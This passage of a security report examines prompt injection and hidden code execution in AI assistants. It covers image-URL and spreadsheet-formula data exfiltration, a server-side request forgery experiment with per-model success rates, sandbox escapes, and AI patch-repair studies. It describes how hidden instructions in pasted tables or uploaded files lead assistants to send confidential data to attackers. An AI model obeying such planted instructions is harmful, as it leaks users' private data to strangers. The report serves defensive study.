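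The repeated flaws also suggest that fixing one display path at a time is not enough while the main process will carry out any request from the page. Wiz's *CVE-2026-23733* recommends restricting the functions that the page can call and isolating untrusted content. For example, if the function for opening links accepted only web addresses, a script in the page could do no more harm through it than it could in a browser.

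### Images that leak data without script

An attacker can take data out of a chat window without running a script. Markdown can include an image by its web address, and the browser requests the image automatically. Whoever runs the server sees the whole address, including any text at the end. If a prompt injection gets the model to put part of the conversation there, the browser sends that text to the attacker's server when it requests the image. NVIDIA notes that Rehberger published this technique in mid-2023 and that its red team still finds applications vulnerable to it. Links can leak data the same way, but the user has to click them.

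This leaks data but does not execute code. The attacker receives only what the model can put into the address from its context, such as the conversation or an uploaded document. Script running in the page can also fetch data outside that context and act in the user's account. The leak needs a separate fix, because a sanitiser that removes script usually leaves images in place as ordinary formatting. An application with no XSS can therefore still leak data through them.

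NVIDIA therefore recommends a content security policy that permits images only from a list of trusted sites. Such a list can still permit too much. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, described a January 2026 case in which Superhuman, an email application with an AI assistant, allowed images from docs.google.com. That domain also hosts Google Forms, which can store data sent in the address of a request, so an instruction in one email could get the assistant to send the contents of dozens of others to an attacker's form. Superhuman treated the report as a high priority and fixed the flaw. PandasAI's filter had the same weakness, because permitting one library also permitted everything reachable through it.

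### How much depends on the model

These leaks require a model to write an address chosen by an attacker, and models differ greatly in how readily they do so. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, August 2026) describes eight classic web flaws that can reappear in applications built on language models. XSS is among them, with the DeepSeek case as the example, but the paper reports experiments only on server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a server to contact an address that the attacker can't reach directly.

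The researchers built TicketOracle, a chat assistant for concert tickets. Its model had a single tool, which fetched any web address it was given. The same machine also ran an administrative service that held user records and accepted requests only from that machine. In four of the five attacks, someone typing into the chat tried to find out which services were running, read the user records, delete data, or trigger an operation that returned no visible result. In the fifth, the attacker planted an instruction in a concert review, and an innocent user then asked about the concert.

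In April 2026 they ran each attack ten times against seven models. They also tried a stricter prompt that listed the permitted addresses and told the model to refuse all others. The stricter prompt stopped every attack typed into the chat, so the table shows its results only for the planted review.

| Model | Typed attacks that succeeded, ordinary prompt (of 40) | Planted review, ordinary prompt (of 10) | Planted review, stricter prompt (of 10) |
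|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 40 | 6 | 10 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 37 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 36 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 13 | 5 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The application was the same for every model, so a developer could have made it much safer or much more dangerous just by switching models. The two models that resisted every attack were among the newest tested, and current models may well do better.

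The zeros are weaker evidence than they look, however. All ten attempts at each attack took place in one conversation, so a model that had refused once could see its refusal on later attempts. Claude's refusals became shorter and firmer over the attempts. The researchers also didn't adapt their wording to the models that resisted, which a determined attacker would do.

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian emphasize the Llama result, where the planted review succeeded more often with the stricter prompt than without it. But they had also added text to the review to counter the stricter prompt, so the two success rates are for different attacks. The result still shows that a list of permitted addresses in a prompt can fail completely. They mainly recommend that the application build each address itself from a concert's identifier, after checking that the concert exists, so that the model never supplies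 an address.

The experiment measured requests made by a server, and the success rates for getting script or an image address into a reply could be quite different.

### Formulas that contact other servers

A spreadsheet formula is a small program. `=SUM(B2:B13)` adds up twelve monthly figures, and the spreadsheet runs it as soon as it is in a cell and again whenever one of the figures changes. Most functions only calculate, but a few contact other computers. `IMAGE` fetches a picture from a web address and displays it in the cell. If the address contains figures from the sheet, the server that holds the picture receives them, as with an image in a chat window.

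Anthropic warns about this in its guide to Claude for Excel, an assistant that works inside Microsoft's spreadsheet program. The guide lists `WEBSERVICE` as a risky function for fetching external data, DDE (an old way for Windows programs to exchange data) for running commands, and `CALL` and `EVALUATE` for running code. The wrong formula could therefore leak a few numbers or, if the spreadsheet program allows it, start a program on the computer.

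People who install such an assistant expect it to edit their sheets, so the editing is not hidden, but they are less likely to realize that filling in a cell can send data to a stranger.

PromptArmor, which sells monitoring of AI products, demonstrated such a leak in *CellShock* in November 2025. A user copies a table of industry growth figures from an outside source into a confidential financial model in Excel. The table contains an instruction in blue text on a blue background. When the user asks Claude for a summary and a chart, Claude inserts an `IMAGE` formula whose address points to the attacker's server and includes figures from the financial model. The image is a single white pixel, so the user sees nothing unusual.

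Claude displayed a permission request first, but the request described the change only as adding a visualisation and setting a range of cells, and didn't show the formula. Excel's own warnings about outside connections don't appear in several common situations, such as when the user created the workbook on the same computer. In some runs Claude also removed the evidence by accident. It checked the cell before the picture had loaded, treated the missing picture as an error, and replaced the formula with an ordinary chart.

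By the time PromptArmor tested the public version on 24 November, Anthropic had clearly improved the warning, but it didn't always appear when it should have, and it didn't display every character of the formula. PromptArmor suspected that a language model was deciding when to show it. Anthropic had also introduced a new default model, Claude Opus 4.5, which was much less vulnerable to the attack, but the attack still worked on the older Sonnet 4.5, which remained available.

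A few months later, PromptArmor found nearly the same flaw in Sheets AI, Ramp's spreadsheet product. According to *Ramp's Sheets AI Exfiltrates Financials*, the assistant inserted the formula without asking the user at all. PromptArmor reported the flaw to Ramp on 19 February 2026 and received no reply until 14 March. Ramp explained that the report had arrived while it was moving between two disclosure programmes, and said two days later that it had resolved the issue. By then, Claude for Excel displayed a red warning with the full text of any formula that could contact another server.

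### A spreadsheet add-on that ran scripts

PromptArmor's *ChatGPT for Google Sheets Exfiltrates Workbooks*, published on 27 May 2026, describes another imported table with an instruction in white text. This time, the instruction caused the assistant to run an external script rather than a formula, with all the permissions the user had given OpenAI's add-on. The add-on was downloaded more than 185,000 times in less than a month.

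The script copied the open workbook to the attacker's server, found a link in it to another workbook, and copied that one too. It repeated this until it had taken 12 workbooks. It could also edit sheets and cover the ChatGPT sidebar with an imitation that recorded whatever the user typed. A leak through an `IMAGE` formula is limited to the data the model writes into one address, whereas this script could look for more data by itself.

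The script ran even when the add-on was set to require the user's approval for edits, and the stop button didn't interrupt it once it had started. According to PromptArmor, OpenAI's documentation didn't mention that the assistant could run scripts with these permissions, which makes this a hidden execution path. OpenAI had sent only an automated reply by the time of publication, 19 days after the report.

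### Where each repair works

Sanitising at the point of display is probably the best general fix for chat windows, because it covers every message and keeps bold text, lists and tables. Encoding everything is simpler and harder to get wrong, but the application then has to create any formatting itself. As the bank's transfer references showed, either method must be applied to the model's output. The application also still needs a policy on where images may come from.

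Some features, such as an assistant that builds interactive pages, can't use a sanitiser because they need to run script. The application can instead display such a page in an isolated frame, a separate area that the browser treats as a different website. Script in the frame can run, but it can't read the surrounding page's login token or call its functions. LobeChat's last flaw depended on a script reaching the command function through the parent window, which a properly isolated frame would have prevented. Isolation doesn't protect data that the application puts inside the frame, so the application also needs to limit the frame's network access.

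In a spreadsheet, the closest equivalent of encoding is to insert a formula as text, so that the cell displays it but doesn't run it. Doing this for every formula would make an assistant much less useful, since people want totals that update. An allowlist would avoid most of that loss. The assistant could insert a formula normally if it uses only functions such as `SUM` and `AVERAGE`, and insert any other formula as text until the user activates it. The check would have to cover the whole formula, because an allowed function can contain one that isn't allowed.

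Anthropic chose user approval instead, which keeps every function available but leaves the decision to someone who may not be able to judge a long web address. Approval works better if the request shows exactly what will run and if ordinary code decides when to ask. A few lines of code can reliably find `IMAGE` in a formula, whereas a language model may miss it or be misled by the same text that misled the assistant. Approval also has to cover every way the assistant can act. In ChatGPT for Google Sheets, it applied to edits, but the script could run without it.

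## Hosted assistants: file creation and data analysis that run code

OpenAI's Google Sheets add-on ran scripts with the user's permissions, whereas ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft's Copilot can run generated code in a sandbox on the vendor's servers. If a sales manager uploads the orders table to ChatGPT and asks for a bar chart of sales by month, the model may write a Python program much like the one in design B. OpenAI's software runs the program in a container that holds the table, and the manager gets a chart.

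The vendors intended these features to run code. In *32 posts tagged “code-interpreter”*, Willison noted in November 2024 that OpenAI's bug bounty program excludes code execution inside the sandbox because it is "an intended product feature". Getting Vanna to run arbitrary Python led to two CVEs, but doing the same in ChatGPT counts as a flaw only if the code gets out of the sandbox.

The table below compares the three products. The ChatGPT and Claude columns describe late 2026 and draw mainly on OpenAI's *Data analysis with ChatGPT* and Anthropic's *Create and edit files with Claude*. The Copilot column describes April 2025 and comes from Bernard's *How we Rooted Copilot* (2025), by a researcher at the security company Eye Security.

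| | ChatGPT, ordinary chat | Claude | Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user sees | An answer, table or chart | A finished document or chart, with summaries of the steps | A reply, sometimes with a file to download |
| What runs | Mainly Python | Python, JavaScript and operating-system commands | Python and operating-system commands |
| Where it runs | OpenAI's servers | Anthropic's servers | Microsoft's servers |
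| What the code can contact | No outside websites | Approved software sites, if network access is on | Nothing outside the container |
| On by default | Yes | Yes, but on the Enterprise plan only for new organisations | Yes, after an update |
| What an administrator can switch off | Downloads from the web for analysis | Code execution and network access, separately | Bernard describes no setting |

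### ChatGPT: from Code Interpreter to data analysis

OpenAI first gave the feature a technical name, Code Interpreter, and a technical description. Datanami's *OpenAI Releases ChatGPT Code Interpreter, ‘Your Personal Data Analyst’* (2023) quotes the company as offering a Python interpreter in a "sandboxed, firewalled execution environment".

In August 2023 OpenAI renamed Code Interpreter to Advanced Data Analysis. ITPro mentioned the new name in its coverage of a new business plan, *ChatGPT Enterprise launches with enhanced data security and record performance*. Pluralsight complained in *ChatGPT's Code Interpreter is now Advanced Data Analysis* (2023) that OpenAI had hidden the change in its release notes. By May 2024, OpenAI was calling the feature "data analysis" in *Improvements to data analysis in ChatGPT* (2024), and the current help page uses the same name. Developers who build on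 OpenAI's models still get it as Code Interpreter, according to Real Python's *OpenAI Code Interpreter*. These developers, whose version has "code" in its name, are also the people most likely to guess that a data-analysis feature runs code.

Despite the new name, users can still see the program ChatGPT runs. OpenAI explains that ChatGPT writes and runs Python for some tasks, and advises users to review the code before relying on the result. The University of Maine System's *ChatGPT*, a guide for university staff and students, describes a "View Analysis" option that displays the code. Users who have read either page should know that code runs.

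OpenAI has been slower to document what the container can do. In January, *ChatGPT Containers can now run bash, pip/npm install packages, and download files* (Willison, 2026) reported that ChatGPT could run operating-system commands directly, install extra software packages and fetch files from the web, even in a free account. Willison could find no documentation of these abilities. The container still couldn't make ordinary outside requests. Packages came through an OpenAI server, and a separate tool downloaded files. That tool refused an address Willison had asked ChatGPT to assemble, because the address had not already appeared in the conversation. This is a useful safeguard against leaks like those through image addresses in chat windows. According to a news.baeke.info (2026) summary of a later Willison post, ordinary chat had apparently lost the ability to install packages by late August.

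ChatGPT Work, which OpenAI announced in July 2026, has far fewer restrictions. It is an agent for longer tasks, available to subscribers who pay at least $20 a month, and its cloud container can contact outside servers. Willison points out that phone users get this access just by switching from "Chat" to "Work". The desktop version can also run programs on the user's computer. Latent Space's *Unpacking ChatGPT Work* observes that OpenAI has removed the interface controls that would reveal a coding agent.

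OpenAI's *Managing workspace settings in ChatGPT Enterprise* lists separate administrator switches for the cloud and local versions of Work, but its example settings include none for ordinary data analysis. The nearest control is Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that administrators can assign to particular members. According to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, the setting restricts browsing to stored copies of web pages and stops ChatGPT from downloading files for analysis. ChatGPT can still analyse files that the user uploads.

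### Claude: file creation with a network connection

Anthropic introduced its version on 9 September 2025 as a way to create and edit spreadsheets, documents, slides and PDFs. The announcement did not mention code execution, and its last lines warned that the feature gave Claude internet access, which might put data at risk. Willison (2025), in *My review of Claude’s new Code Interpreter*, accused Anthropic of burying the main news that Claude could now run Python and JavaScript on a server. He found a description of Python scripts about halfway down the help page.

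Willison also objected to the name on the user's settings page, "Upgraded file creation and analysis". Claude already had an "Analysis tool", which ran JavaScript in the user's browser, and turning on one feature turned off the other. The older tool's description said that Claude could "write and run code", but the description of its replacement, which could do more, mentioned only network access and security risks.

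A proxy server blocked ordinary websites when Willison tried to reach them from the container, but he could install a Python package. Anthropic's allowlist covered its own services, several sites that distribute software packages, and GitHub. Willison suspected that Anthropic still warned about leaks because of GitHub, where anyone can open an account and an attacker might find many ways to receive data. Superhuman's list of permitted image sites had a similar gap because it included docs.google.com.

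Anthropic described the danger more candidly in the help page than in the announcement. According to the help page, someone could hide instructions in a file or website and trick Claude into running untrusted code in the sandbox, or into reading private data from a connected source and sending it out. Anthropic advised users to watch Claude and stop it if it accessed data unexpectedly. Willison thought this unfairly passed the problem to users, though he wasn't sure what else Anthropic could do. Watching is a weak defence because the feature's main attraction is that users can ask for a report and wait for it.

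The defaults have become more permissive since then. At launch, the feature was off for Enterprise organisations, and individual members on every plan had to turn it on, according to PPC Land's *Claude launches file creation for professional documents*. Anthropic now enables it by default on all plans, including the free one, and for new Enterprise organisations. Network access to approved sites is also on by default for individual users, but off for new Enterprise organisations. For the Team plan, the help page lists the default as off in one place and as on for package sites in another, so Team owners should check the setting itself.

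Owners of Team and Enterprise organisations can turn off code execution. If they leave it on, they can block network access, allow only package sites, add other sites they choose, or allow nearly the whole internet. Enterprise owners can also limit code execution to certain roles, according to Anthropic's *Manage custom roles on Enterprise plans*.

Anthropic's version for developers has a plainer name, the "code execution tool", and a stricter container. The container has no internet access, so the code can use only packages that Anthropic has already installed. That can be inconvenient, but it shows that a code-running feature can be useful without a network connection. Anthropic could have made the same choice for free accounts and let users turn on the network when they needed it.

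### Copilot: two attempts on the sandbox

Microsoft added a Python sandbox to the business version of Copilot in April 2025. Bernard says it did this silently, which would make this the most hidden of the three features at launch. Eye Security examined the sandbox and found a flaw that gave it full administrator rights inside the container.

The researchers gained "absolutely nothing" from those rights, in Bernard's words. They found no interesting files, the container allowed no outgoing traffic, and Microsoft had patched every known way of breaking out of it. In an online discussion of the finding, *How We Rooted Copilot* (2025), Willison added that an attacker could at most have damaged a container that nobody else used. Eye Security reported the flaw on 18 April. On 25 July Microsoft told the firm that it had fixed the flaw and rated it moderate, which was too low for a payment. Microsoft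 did acknowledge the researchers publicly.

A second team, from the data-security company Rubrik, got further in 2026. The researchers escaped from the sandbox of Microsoft 365 Copilot and reached the cloud servers behind it, potentially exposing a customer's stored files, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI sandbox escape exposes gaps in enterprise assistant security* (2026). Fiehler explains in *Phantom Keystrokes* (2026) that the attack began with hidden instructions in a document that an employee uploaded for an ordinary task. The attack also depended on a separate flaw in the surrounding cloud system. Microsoft fixed the problem before Rubrik published. A sandbox escape is serious, though Rubrik had an interest in making the finding sound important because it sells products for controlling AI agents and sponsored the SiliconANGLE interview.

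The Rubrik case is consistent with NVIDIA's advice to rely on isolation rather than filters, but it shows that a sandbox is no more secure than the system around it, so a vendor has to maintain both.

Hosting makes that maintenance easier. When Microsoft fixes Copilot's servers, every customer gets the fix, whereas many people still download versions of Semantic Kernel from before its fix. But the vendor can add capabilities just as quickly. Copilot's sandbox and the new commands in ChatGPT were both added this way, and an administrator's assessment of either product from a month earlier would have been out of date.

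### What isolation protects

A sandbox, which older versions of Vanna lacked, protects the machines outside it. A hostile program in ChatGPT's ordinary container can't search the sales manager's laptop, and if the isolation holds, it can't reach OpenAI's other systems or another customer's files.

Files inside the container are still exposed, as they are in PandasAI's optional container. Anthropic's *Using Cowork*, a guide to its agent for office tasks, says that isolation "doesn't change what Claude can read or do through the access you've granted."

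Suppose the manager uploads the orders table together with a supplier's price list that contains a hidden instruction. If the model follows the instruction, the program it writes can read both files. The program can change the totals in the manager's spreadsheet even without a network connection, and with one it may also be able to send the orders to the supplier. OpenAI accepts that even in Lockdown Mode, an instruction in an uploaded file could still lead to an incorrect answer.

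The finished spreadsheet also leaves the sandbox. An `IMAGE` formula containing a stranger's web address may do nothing in the container, but Excel may contact that address when the manager opens the file. The vendor's isolation no longer applies then, so the application should check the files it returns as well as the code it runs.

Blocking the container's network connection doesn't necessarily cut off the assistant either. In Willison's test of Claude, the container couldn't open ordinary websites, but Claude could fetch web pages with a separate tool and pass their contents to the container. Anthropic claims that disabling network access "eliminates this risk entirely", meaning the risk that data leaves the sandbox. But according to a note on the same page, connections through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of linking assistants to other services, stay open whatever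 the network setting. An administrator who wants to keep data in the sandbox has to review those connections too.

A vendor can also keep certain data separate from code execution. After Claude has used someone's linked accounts in Anthropic's Personal Finance feature, it may no longer be able to run code in that chat. Anthropic gives no reason on the help page, but the rule makes it harder for a program to access bank details. It also means Claude may be unable to produce an Excel file of the month's spending, although it can still write a plain text table.

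### Whether the name should mention code

There is a strong case for giving these features everyday names. Ethan Mollick had early access to Code Interpreter and considered it the most useful way of working with AI he had tried. In *What AI can do with a toolbox... Getting started with Code Interpreter*, published in his newsletter One Useful Thing, he called the name terrible because the feature might be most useful to people who do not code at all. Someone in an accounts department could see the name, assume the feature was for programmers and keep adding up columns by hand.

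Users on OpenAI's forum disagreed about the replacement name. In the thread *API for Advanced Data Analytics*, one thought OpenAI had found the right name for its audience, while another would have preferred "python notebook sandbox function". The second name is accurate but would put off most of the people Mollick had in mind.

An everyday name can make a feature's risks harder to judge. A security team reviewing a feature for "creating files" may picture a document template and never ask what the generated program can read or which servers it can contact. An employee deciding whether to upload the payroll may make the same mistake. Both could read the help page, but they would do so only if they suspected there was something to look for.

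Users could tell from a technical name like "Code Interpreter" that code would run, but not whether it could send their files anywhere, which matters more to most of them. A vendor could keep the friendly name and explain next to the switch what runs, where it runs, and what it can read and contact. Even a slightly longer label helps. Anthropic named its setting "Code execution and file creation", which covers both what users get and how Claude makes it. In the newer layout of the settings page, Anthropic has shortened this to "Create and edit files".

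## How common these flaws are and how well they are repaired

Researchers chose where to look for the flaws described so far, so these cases show how hidden code execution happens but not how common it is. Ma and colleagues came closest to counting such flaws, in a study first released in May 2026 and later revised. They took 230 open-source components from Huntr, which pays for reports of flaws in AI software, and found 2,888 vulnerabilities recorded for them across three public databases. Five reviewers sorted the records by hand, because security advisories have no field for whether a language model plays a part in the attack.

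The reviewers classified each flaw by whether an attacker needs a model to exploit it. For example, an attacker could reach the `eval` call in vLLM's tool-call parser only through text that a model had written, so that flaw counts as an LLM-in-the-loop vulnerability. If the same server also let visitors read private files by editing a web address, that would be an ordinary flaw in AI software, because the attack would work without any model output. The final collection, LiLCVE, has 41 LLM-in-the-loop vulnerabilities and 75 ordinary flaws, for a total of 116.

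Ma and colleagues divide the 41 into five classes by what the software does with the model's text. The table sorts cases from earlier sections into these classes by how they work, though some may not be among the 41.

| What the software does with the model's text | Flaws | Earlier cases of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| Runs it as code or evaluates it as an expression | 20 | LangChain's calculator, Vanna's charts, PandasAI, Evaporate, Langroid |
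| Sends it to a database as a query | 7 | The LangChain chain that wrote database queries |
| Uses it to choose an agent's or a tool's action | 7 | Semantic Kernel's file-download helper |
| Displays it | 4 | ChuanhuChatGPT, LobeChat |
| Parses it | 3 | vLLM's tool-call parser |

Almost half the flaws are of the simplest kind, in which the model writes code or an expression and the software runs it. The classes overlap, though. A reviewer could reasonably put the flaw in Semantic Kernel's hotel finder in any of three classes, because the library turned a tool's argument into an expression.

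### What a count of 41 means

The 41 flaws are about 1.4% of the 2,888 records, but this is not the chance that a given AI library has such a flaw. Huntr's list includes web servers, file formats and general machine-learning libraries, many of which never handle a language model's output. Their ordinary bugs lower the percentage without making any chart feature safer. Each record also covers a flaw rather than a project, and a heavily inspected project can have dozens of records.

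The count also depends on the definition. In the first version of the study, Ma and colleagues found 205 LLM-in-the-loop vulnerabilities in the same 2,888 records, five times as many. They also counted flaws in which the model was the target, meaning that the attack changed the model's behaviour or got past its safety training, and this was the model's most common role. The narrower definition is more useful for studying hidden code execution because it leaves out attacks that never get beyond the model.

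These components probably have more than 41 such flaws. The researchers needed flaws they could reproduce to test automatic repairs, so in the first version they had to drop 104 of the 205 from this test, often because the reports were too vague or did not identify the vulnerable code. Other flaws never entered a database. For instance, LlamaIndex's policy exempted Evaporate from CVEs, and the flaws in DeepSeek's chat website and the bank's chatbot were in hosted services, outside the study's open-source components. A study of public records also misses flaws that nobody has reported, which automated tools such as LLMSmith can find.

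About 51% of the 41 flaws are rated critical, meaning a CVSS score of at least 9. The share was 23% among the 205 flaws in the first version, and a lower share is expected there because that version also counted attacks that only changed the model's behaviour. The revised paper's abstract and main text are inconsistent about how much more severe the 41 are than other flaws, so the 51% is safer to rely on than that comparison.

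Even that figure is uncertain. Vanna's chart flaw, for example, is critical under only one of its two severity scores. Bug bounties may also attract reports of severe flaws, because those tend to pay better. LLM-in-the-loop vulnerabilities seem to be a small but unusually dangerous share of recorded vulnerabilities.

### Why another study found a larger share

A 2025 study that Ma and colleagues cite covers 529 vulnerabilities in the language model supply chain, which is all the software used to build and run the models, from data preparation tools to vector databases and agent frameworks. Of those vulnerabilities, 25.1% came from improper neutralization, a failure to make text harmless before another program interprets it. This category includes model output that software uses without checking it.

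The category that accounts for 25.1% of flaws in AI software groups them by programming mistake, whether or not the text came from a model. The figure therefore does not mean that a quarter of the flaws involve dangerous model output. For example, the category includes a login form that inserts a username into a database query even if no model is involved, while LiLCVE would count that as an ordinary flaw. The two studies also start from different sets of software, so 25.1% and 1.4% can both be right.

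In the larger study, developers had released fixes for 300 of the 529 vulnerabilities, but 8% of those fixes were ineffective, and 34 vulnerabilities came back as a result. Similarly, LangChain's calculator and LlamaIndex's table filter received new CVEs after their first fixes.

### Testing automatic repairs

Ma and colleagues tested whether AI could make better repairs, using coding agents, which are programs that let a language model explore a project and edit its files. They tried 20 combinations of five agents and four models, which ranged from GPT-4o, released in 2024, to models from late 2025 and 2026. Each agent received the vulnerable project and a description of the flaw, and had to produce a patch.

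A patch counted as a success only if it passed both a security test and a test of the feature's normal functions. Without the second test, an agent could have passed by deleting Vanna's charts. For the security test, the researchers fed the patched program hostile text of the kind a tricked model might write, rather than trying to trick a live model. They included variants of the original attack, much as NVIDIA had done with PandasAI's filter.

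On average, the combinations repaired 25.8% of the LLM-in-the-loop vulnerabilities and 36.6% of the ordinary ones. The paper's results table shows that the LLM-in-the-loop vulnerabilities were harder to repair, although its text reverses the two groups in one example, about the agent OpenHands.

Average repair rates also vary by class. The agents repaired 34% of the flaws involving generated code or expressions, but only 12% of those involving queries, 9% for agent or tool actions and 8% for display. The rate was highest for parsing, at 55%, but that class has only three flaws, so one easy case can change the average considerably.

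An `exec` or `eval` call is probably easier to repair because an agent can find it by searching for a single word and can sometimes replace it with a safer function, such as `ast.literal_eval`. A call that sends a query to a database looks normal, so the agent has to work out that a model wrote the query and then decide which queries the feature should still permit. Display flaws are awkward to repair because a message can reach the screen by several routes, as in ChuanhuChatGPT.

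### Filtering a query or limiting the database

A flaw in LlamaIndex, CVE-2024-12911, shows why query flaws are hard to repair. The affected feature has a model write SQL to answer a question and then runs that SQL. Someone who can influence the question may be able to make the feature run a query that does more than look up an answer.

One way to repair this is to search the query for forbidden keywords, such as `DELETE` or `UPDATE`, before running it. Ma and colleagues contrast such filtering with a rule that the database enforces. The filter checks only the text, so it may reject a harmless query about a column called "last update" yet miss a harmful command that isn't on its list. A database has to determine what a query will do before running it, so if it permits only reading, as Vanna's hardening guide recommends, it will reject a command to delete a table however the model phrases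 it.

Even with a read-only rule, a query can read any table the account can read, and a badly written one can keep the database busy for a long time. But an administrator can understand and adjust these limits.

The first version of the study describes an agent that did even less to repair a related LlamaIndex flaw, CVE-2024-12909, in a feature for questions about financial data. The agent wrapped the model's query in `text`, a function from a widely used database library that labels a string as SQL without checking what the SQL does, so the database ran the same query as before. The agent apparently identified a database flaw and applied something resembling the usual remedy, but it didn't account for the whole query coming from an untrusted source. A parameterised query would not have helped much either, because no developer had written any part of the query.

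The agent's fix for Vanna's chart flaw had the opposite problem. It blocked more than 20 kinds of Python syntax, including imports and loops, and removed all of Python's built-in functions. This stopped the attack but also broke ordinary charts. Ma and colleagues call the result unacceptable for a library that depends on flexible charts.

Nobody would want that patch, but the example also shows a limit of the experiment. The best repair for Vanna may have been to stop running generated Python and have the model write a chart description, as Vanna 2.0's chart tool does. A test that expects the old feature to keep working could fail that redesign. Developers can decide to accept a little less flexibility, but an agent told to fix one flaw usually can't make that choice for them.

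Incomplete repairs and broken features were also the most common problems overall. In 507 of the 626 failed attempts in the first version, the agent produced a patch that fitted into the code. More than 70% of those patches left the program open to attack or damaged its normal functions.

### Do newer models repair these flaws fully?

The average of 25.8% combines strong and weak models, so it understates what the best combinations can do. In the first version, OpenHands repaired 9 of 101 flaws with GPT-4o and 54 with GPT-5.2-Codex, a newer coding model. Repairs rose less among the 28 flaws that involved prompt injection, from 1 to 8.

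The password-manager company 1Password tested two later models, ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet explain that they chose six serious flaws whose fixes involved several files, functions or routes through the code. They limited the choice to flaws disclosed between March and May 2026 so that the models were unlikely to have been trained on the official fixes. Four were in conventional software: Chrome, the Linux kernel, the mail server Exim and the messaging system ActiveMQ. The other two were in AI software: Spring AI, a library for building applications on language models, and Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant.

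1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) reports 6,480 attempts by language models to patch software flaws. The researchers excluded 400 attempts because the model had looked for the official fix. Of the remaining patches, 26.0% fixed the flaw without causing other problems. Another 20.1% fixed it but changed how the program behaved, for example by rejecting valid input. The other 53.9% left the flaw open, added a new one, or did both. Correct guidance about the flaw and its repair raised the share of clean fixes to 31%, and wrong guidance lowered it to 15%.

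The Spring AI flaw is the most relevant of the six because the software passed outside text to an unsafe expression evaluator, much as LangChain's repaired calculator did. Both models often tried to make certain characters in the text harmless before it reached the evaluator. 1Password considers a restricted evaluator the correct fix. The models' patches might stop the demonstrated attack, but a different input could still run code through the same evaluator. NumExpr's text filter had the same basic weakness.

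The 26.0% figure has drawn strong criticism, and some of it is justified. The two models graded the patches themselves. The hostile blog post *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password*, from flyingpenguin, points out that by the paper's own account these grades matched human review only 65.9% of the time. The post also reports that 248 patches for the Linux flaw repeated a bug from the maintainers' first official fix, and that the graders caught only 24 of them. The graders also scored some defective Chrome patches as clean. These errors suggest that the true success rate in this experiment was lower than 26.0%, so they don't support the accusation that 1Password made the models look bad.

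Other choices made the task harder than necessary. *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, Wheeler's guide from the Open Source Security Foundation, summarises a review by the security firm Trail of Bits. The firm found that some prompts told the models to apply the wrong fix or forbade testing, and that the models ran at their default settings rather than with the most reasoning available. It also found that 86% of the patches it examined blocked the supplied attack. *FLAWED's Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research* (Hussain, 2026) notes that Trail of Bits had an interest in the dispute, since it was OpenAI's partner in a patching initiative and had previously employed all three of the paper's authors. Hussain, also a former employee, nevertheless considers the paper poor research.

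The 86% figure greatly overstates how often flaws are repaired, as the review itself acknowledges, because a patch can block one attack and leave the flaw in place. Pogorelec (2026), in *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem*, reports that benchmark scores often fail to distinguish blocking an attack from fixing the flaw. PatchBench, a separate test that Wheeler describes, is meant to avoid this problem by checking that each patch fixes the flaw itself and keeps the program working. On 213 flaws in C and C++ software, AI systems succeeded about half the time. The best agent repaired 59% of the flaws, and 31% were not repaired by any agent.

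Neither PatchBench nor 1Password's study measures how well current models repair hidden execution paths. PatchBench covers different languages and kinds of flaws, 1Password picked difficult cases, and stronger models have appeared since. But the Spring AI patches show that models much stronger than GPT-4o could still block an attack while leaving the dangerous evaluator in place, so a developer can't assume that a newer model's patch is complete.

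An attempted patch in 1Password's experiment cost two to three dollars, including the automatic checks. Confirming that a patch closes every route to the flaw takes longer and needs someone who understands the software. Anthropic told 1Password that generating patches had outpaced verifying them. It recommended testing patches instead of only reading them, and having experts make the final decision.

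## What the cases share and why the path goes unnoticed

The published cases involve very different products, but in each one a program ran text that a model wrote. The table compares nine of them with ChatGPT's data analysis, where the vendor runs generated code on purpose. "On by default" means the path was active unless someone changed a setting.

| Feature | What the user asked for | What the model produced | What interpreted it | On by default | Where it ran | Repair |
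|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain's calculator | The answer to a maths question | A Python program | `exec` | Yes | The application's process | A numeric evaluator, which later needed its own fix |
| Vanna before 2.0 | An answer from a database | A program that draws a chart | `exec` | Yes | The application's process | None for old releases; 2.0 has a chart tool that takes values |
| PandasAI | An answer about a table | A Python program | `exec` | Yes | The application's process, unless the developer adds a sandbox | Filters, later removed, and an optional sandbox |
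| LlamaIndex's Evaporate | Fields from a set of documents | A Python function | `exec` | Yes | The application's process | None recorded |
| Langroid's table agent | An answer about a table | An expression | `eval` in pandas | Yes | The application's process | A filter, which needed a second fix |
| vLLM's tool-call parser | Any task that uses a tool | One argument value | `eval` | No | The model server | Removal of `eval` |
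| Semantic Kernel's hotel finder | Hotels in a city | A city name | `eval` | Yes, with the in-memory store | The application's process | Allowlists, and safe quoting of the value |
| ChuanhuChatGPT | A chat reply | HTML containing script | A web browser | Yes | The reader's browser | Sanitising in the chat window |
| LobeChat on the desktop | A reply with a drawing or diagram | SVG or HTML containing script | The application's built-in browser | Yes | The user's computer | A separate patch for each way of displaying content |
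| ChatGPT's data analysis | A chart or an answer | A Python program | Python | Yes | OpenAI's sandbox | None needed, because OpenAI intends it |

*Practical LLM Security* (Harang, 2024), a Black Hat conference talk by an NVIDIA security architect, reduces most of this to two steps. First, the application asks the model to translate a request into something such as Python code, a database query or a web address. Then it uses that output to get a result. The second step runs with whatever permissions the application has.

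The cases differ in how much functionality a repair removes. LangChain, Vanna, PandasAI and Evaporate had the model write whole programs or functions, so a developer who removes the interpreter also loses some of the flexibility that made the feature attractive. vLLM and Semantic Kernel needed only a value from the model, so repairing them took almost nothing away from users.

The damage depends largely on where the code runs. Code in the application's own process can do the most damage, while a browser or sandbox usually confines it. LobeChat's desktop version was an exception, because it let scripts reach the rest of the computer.

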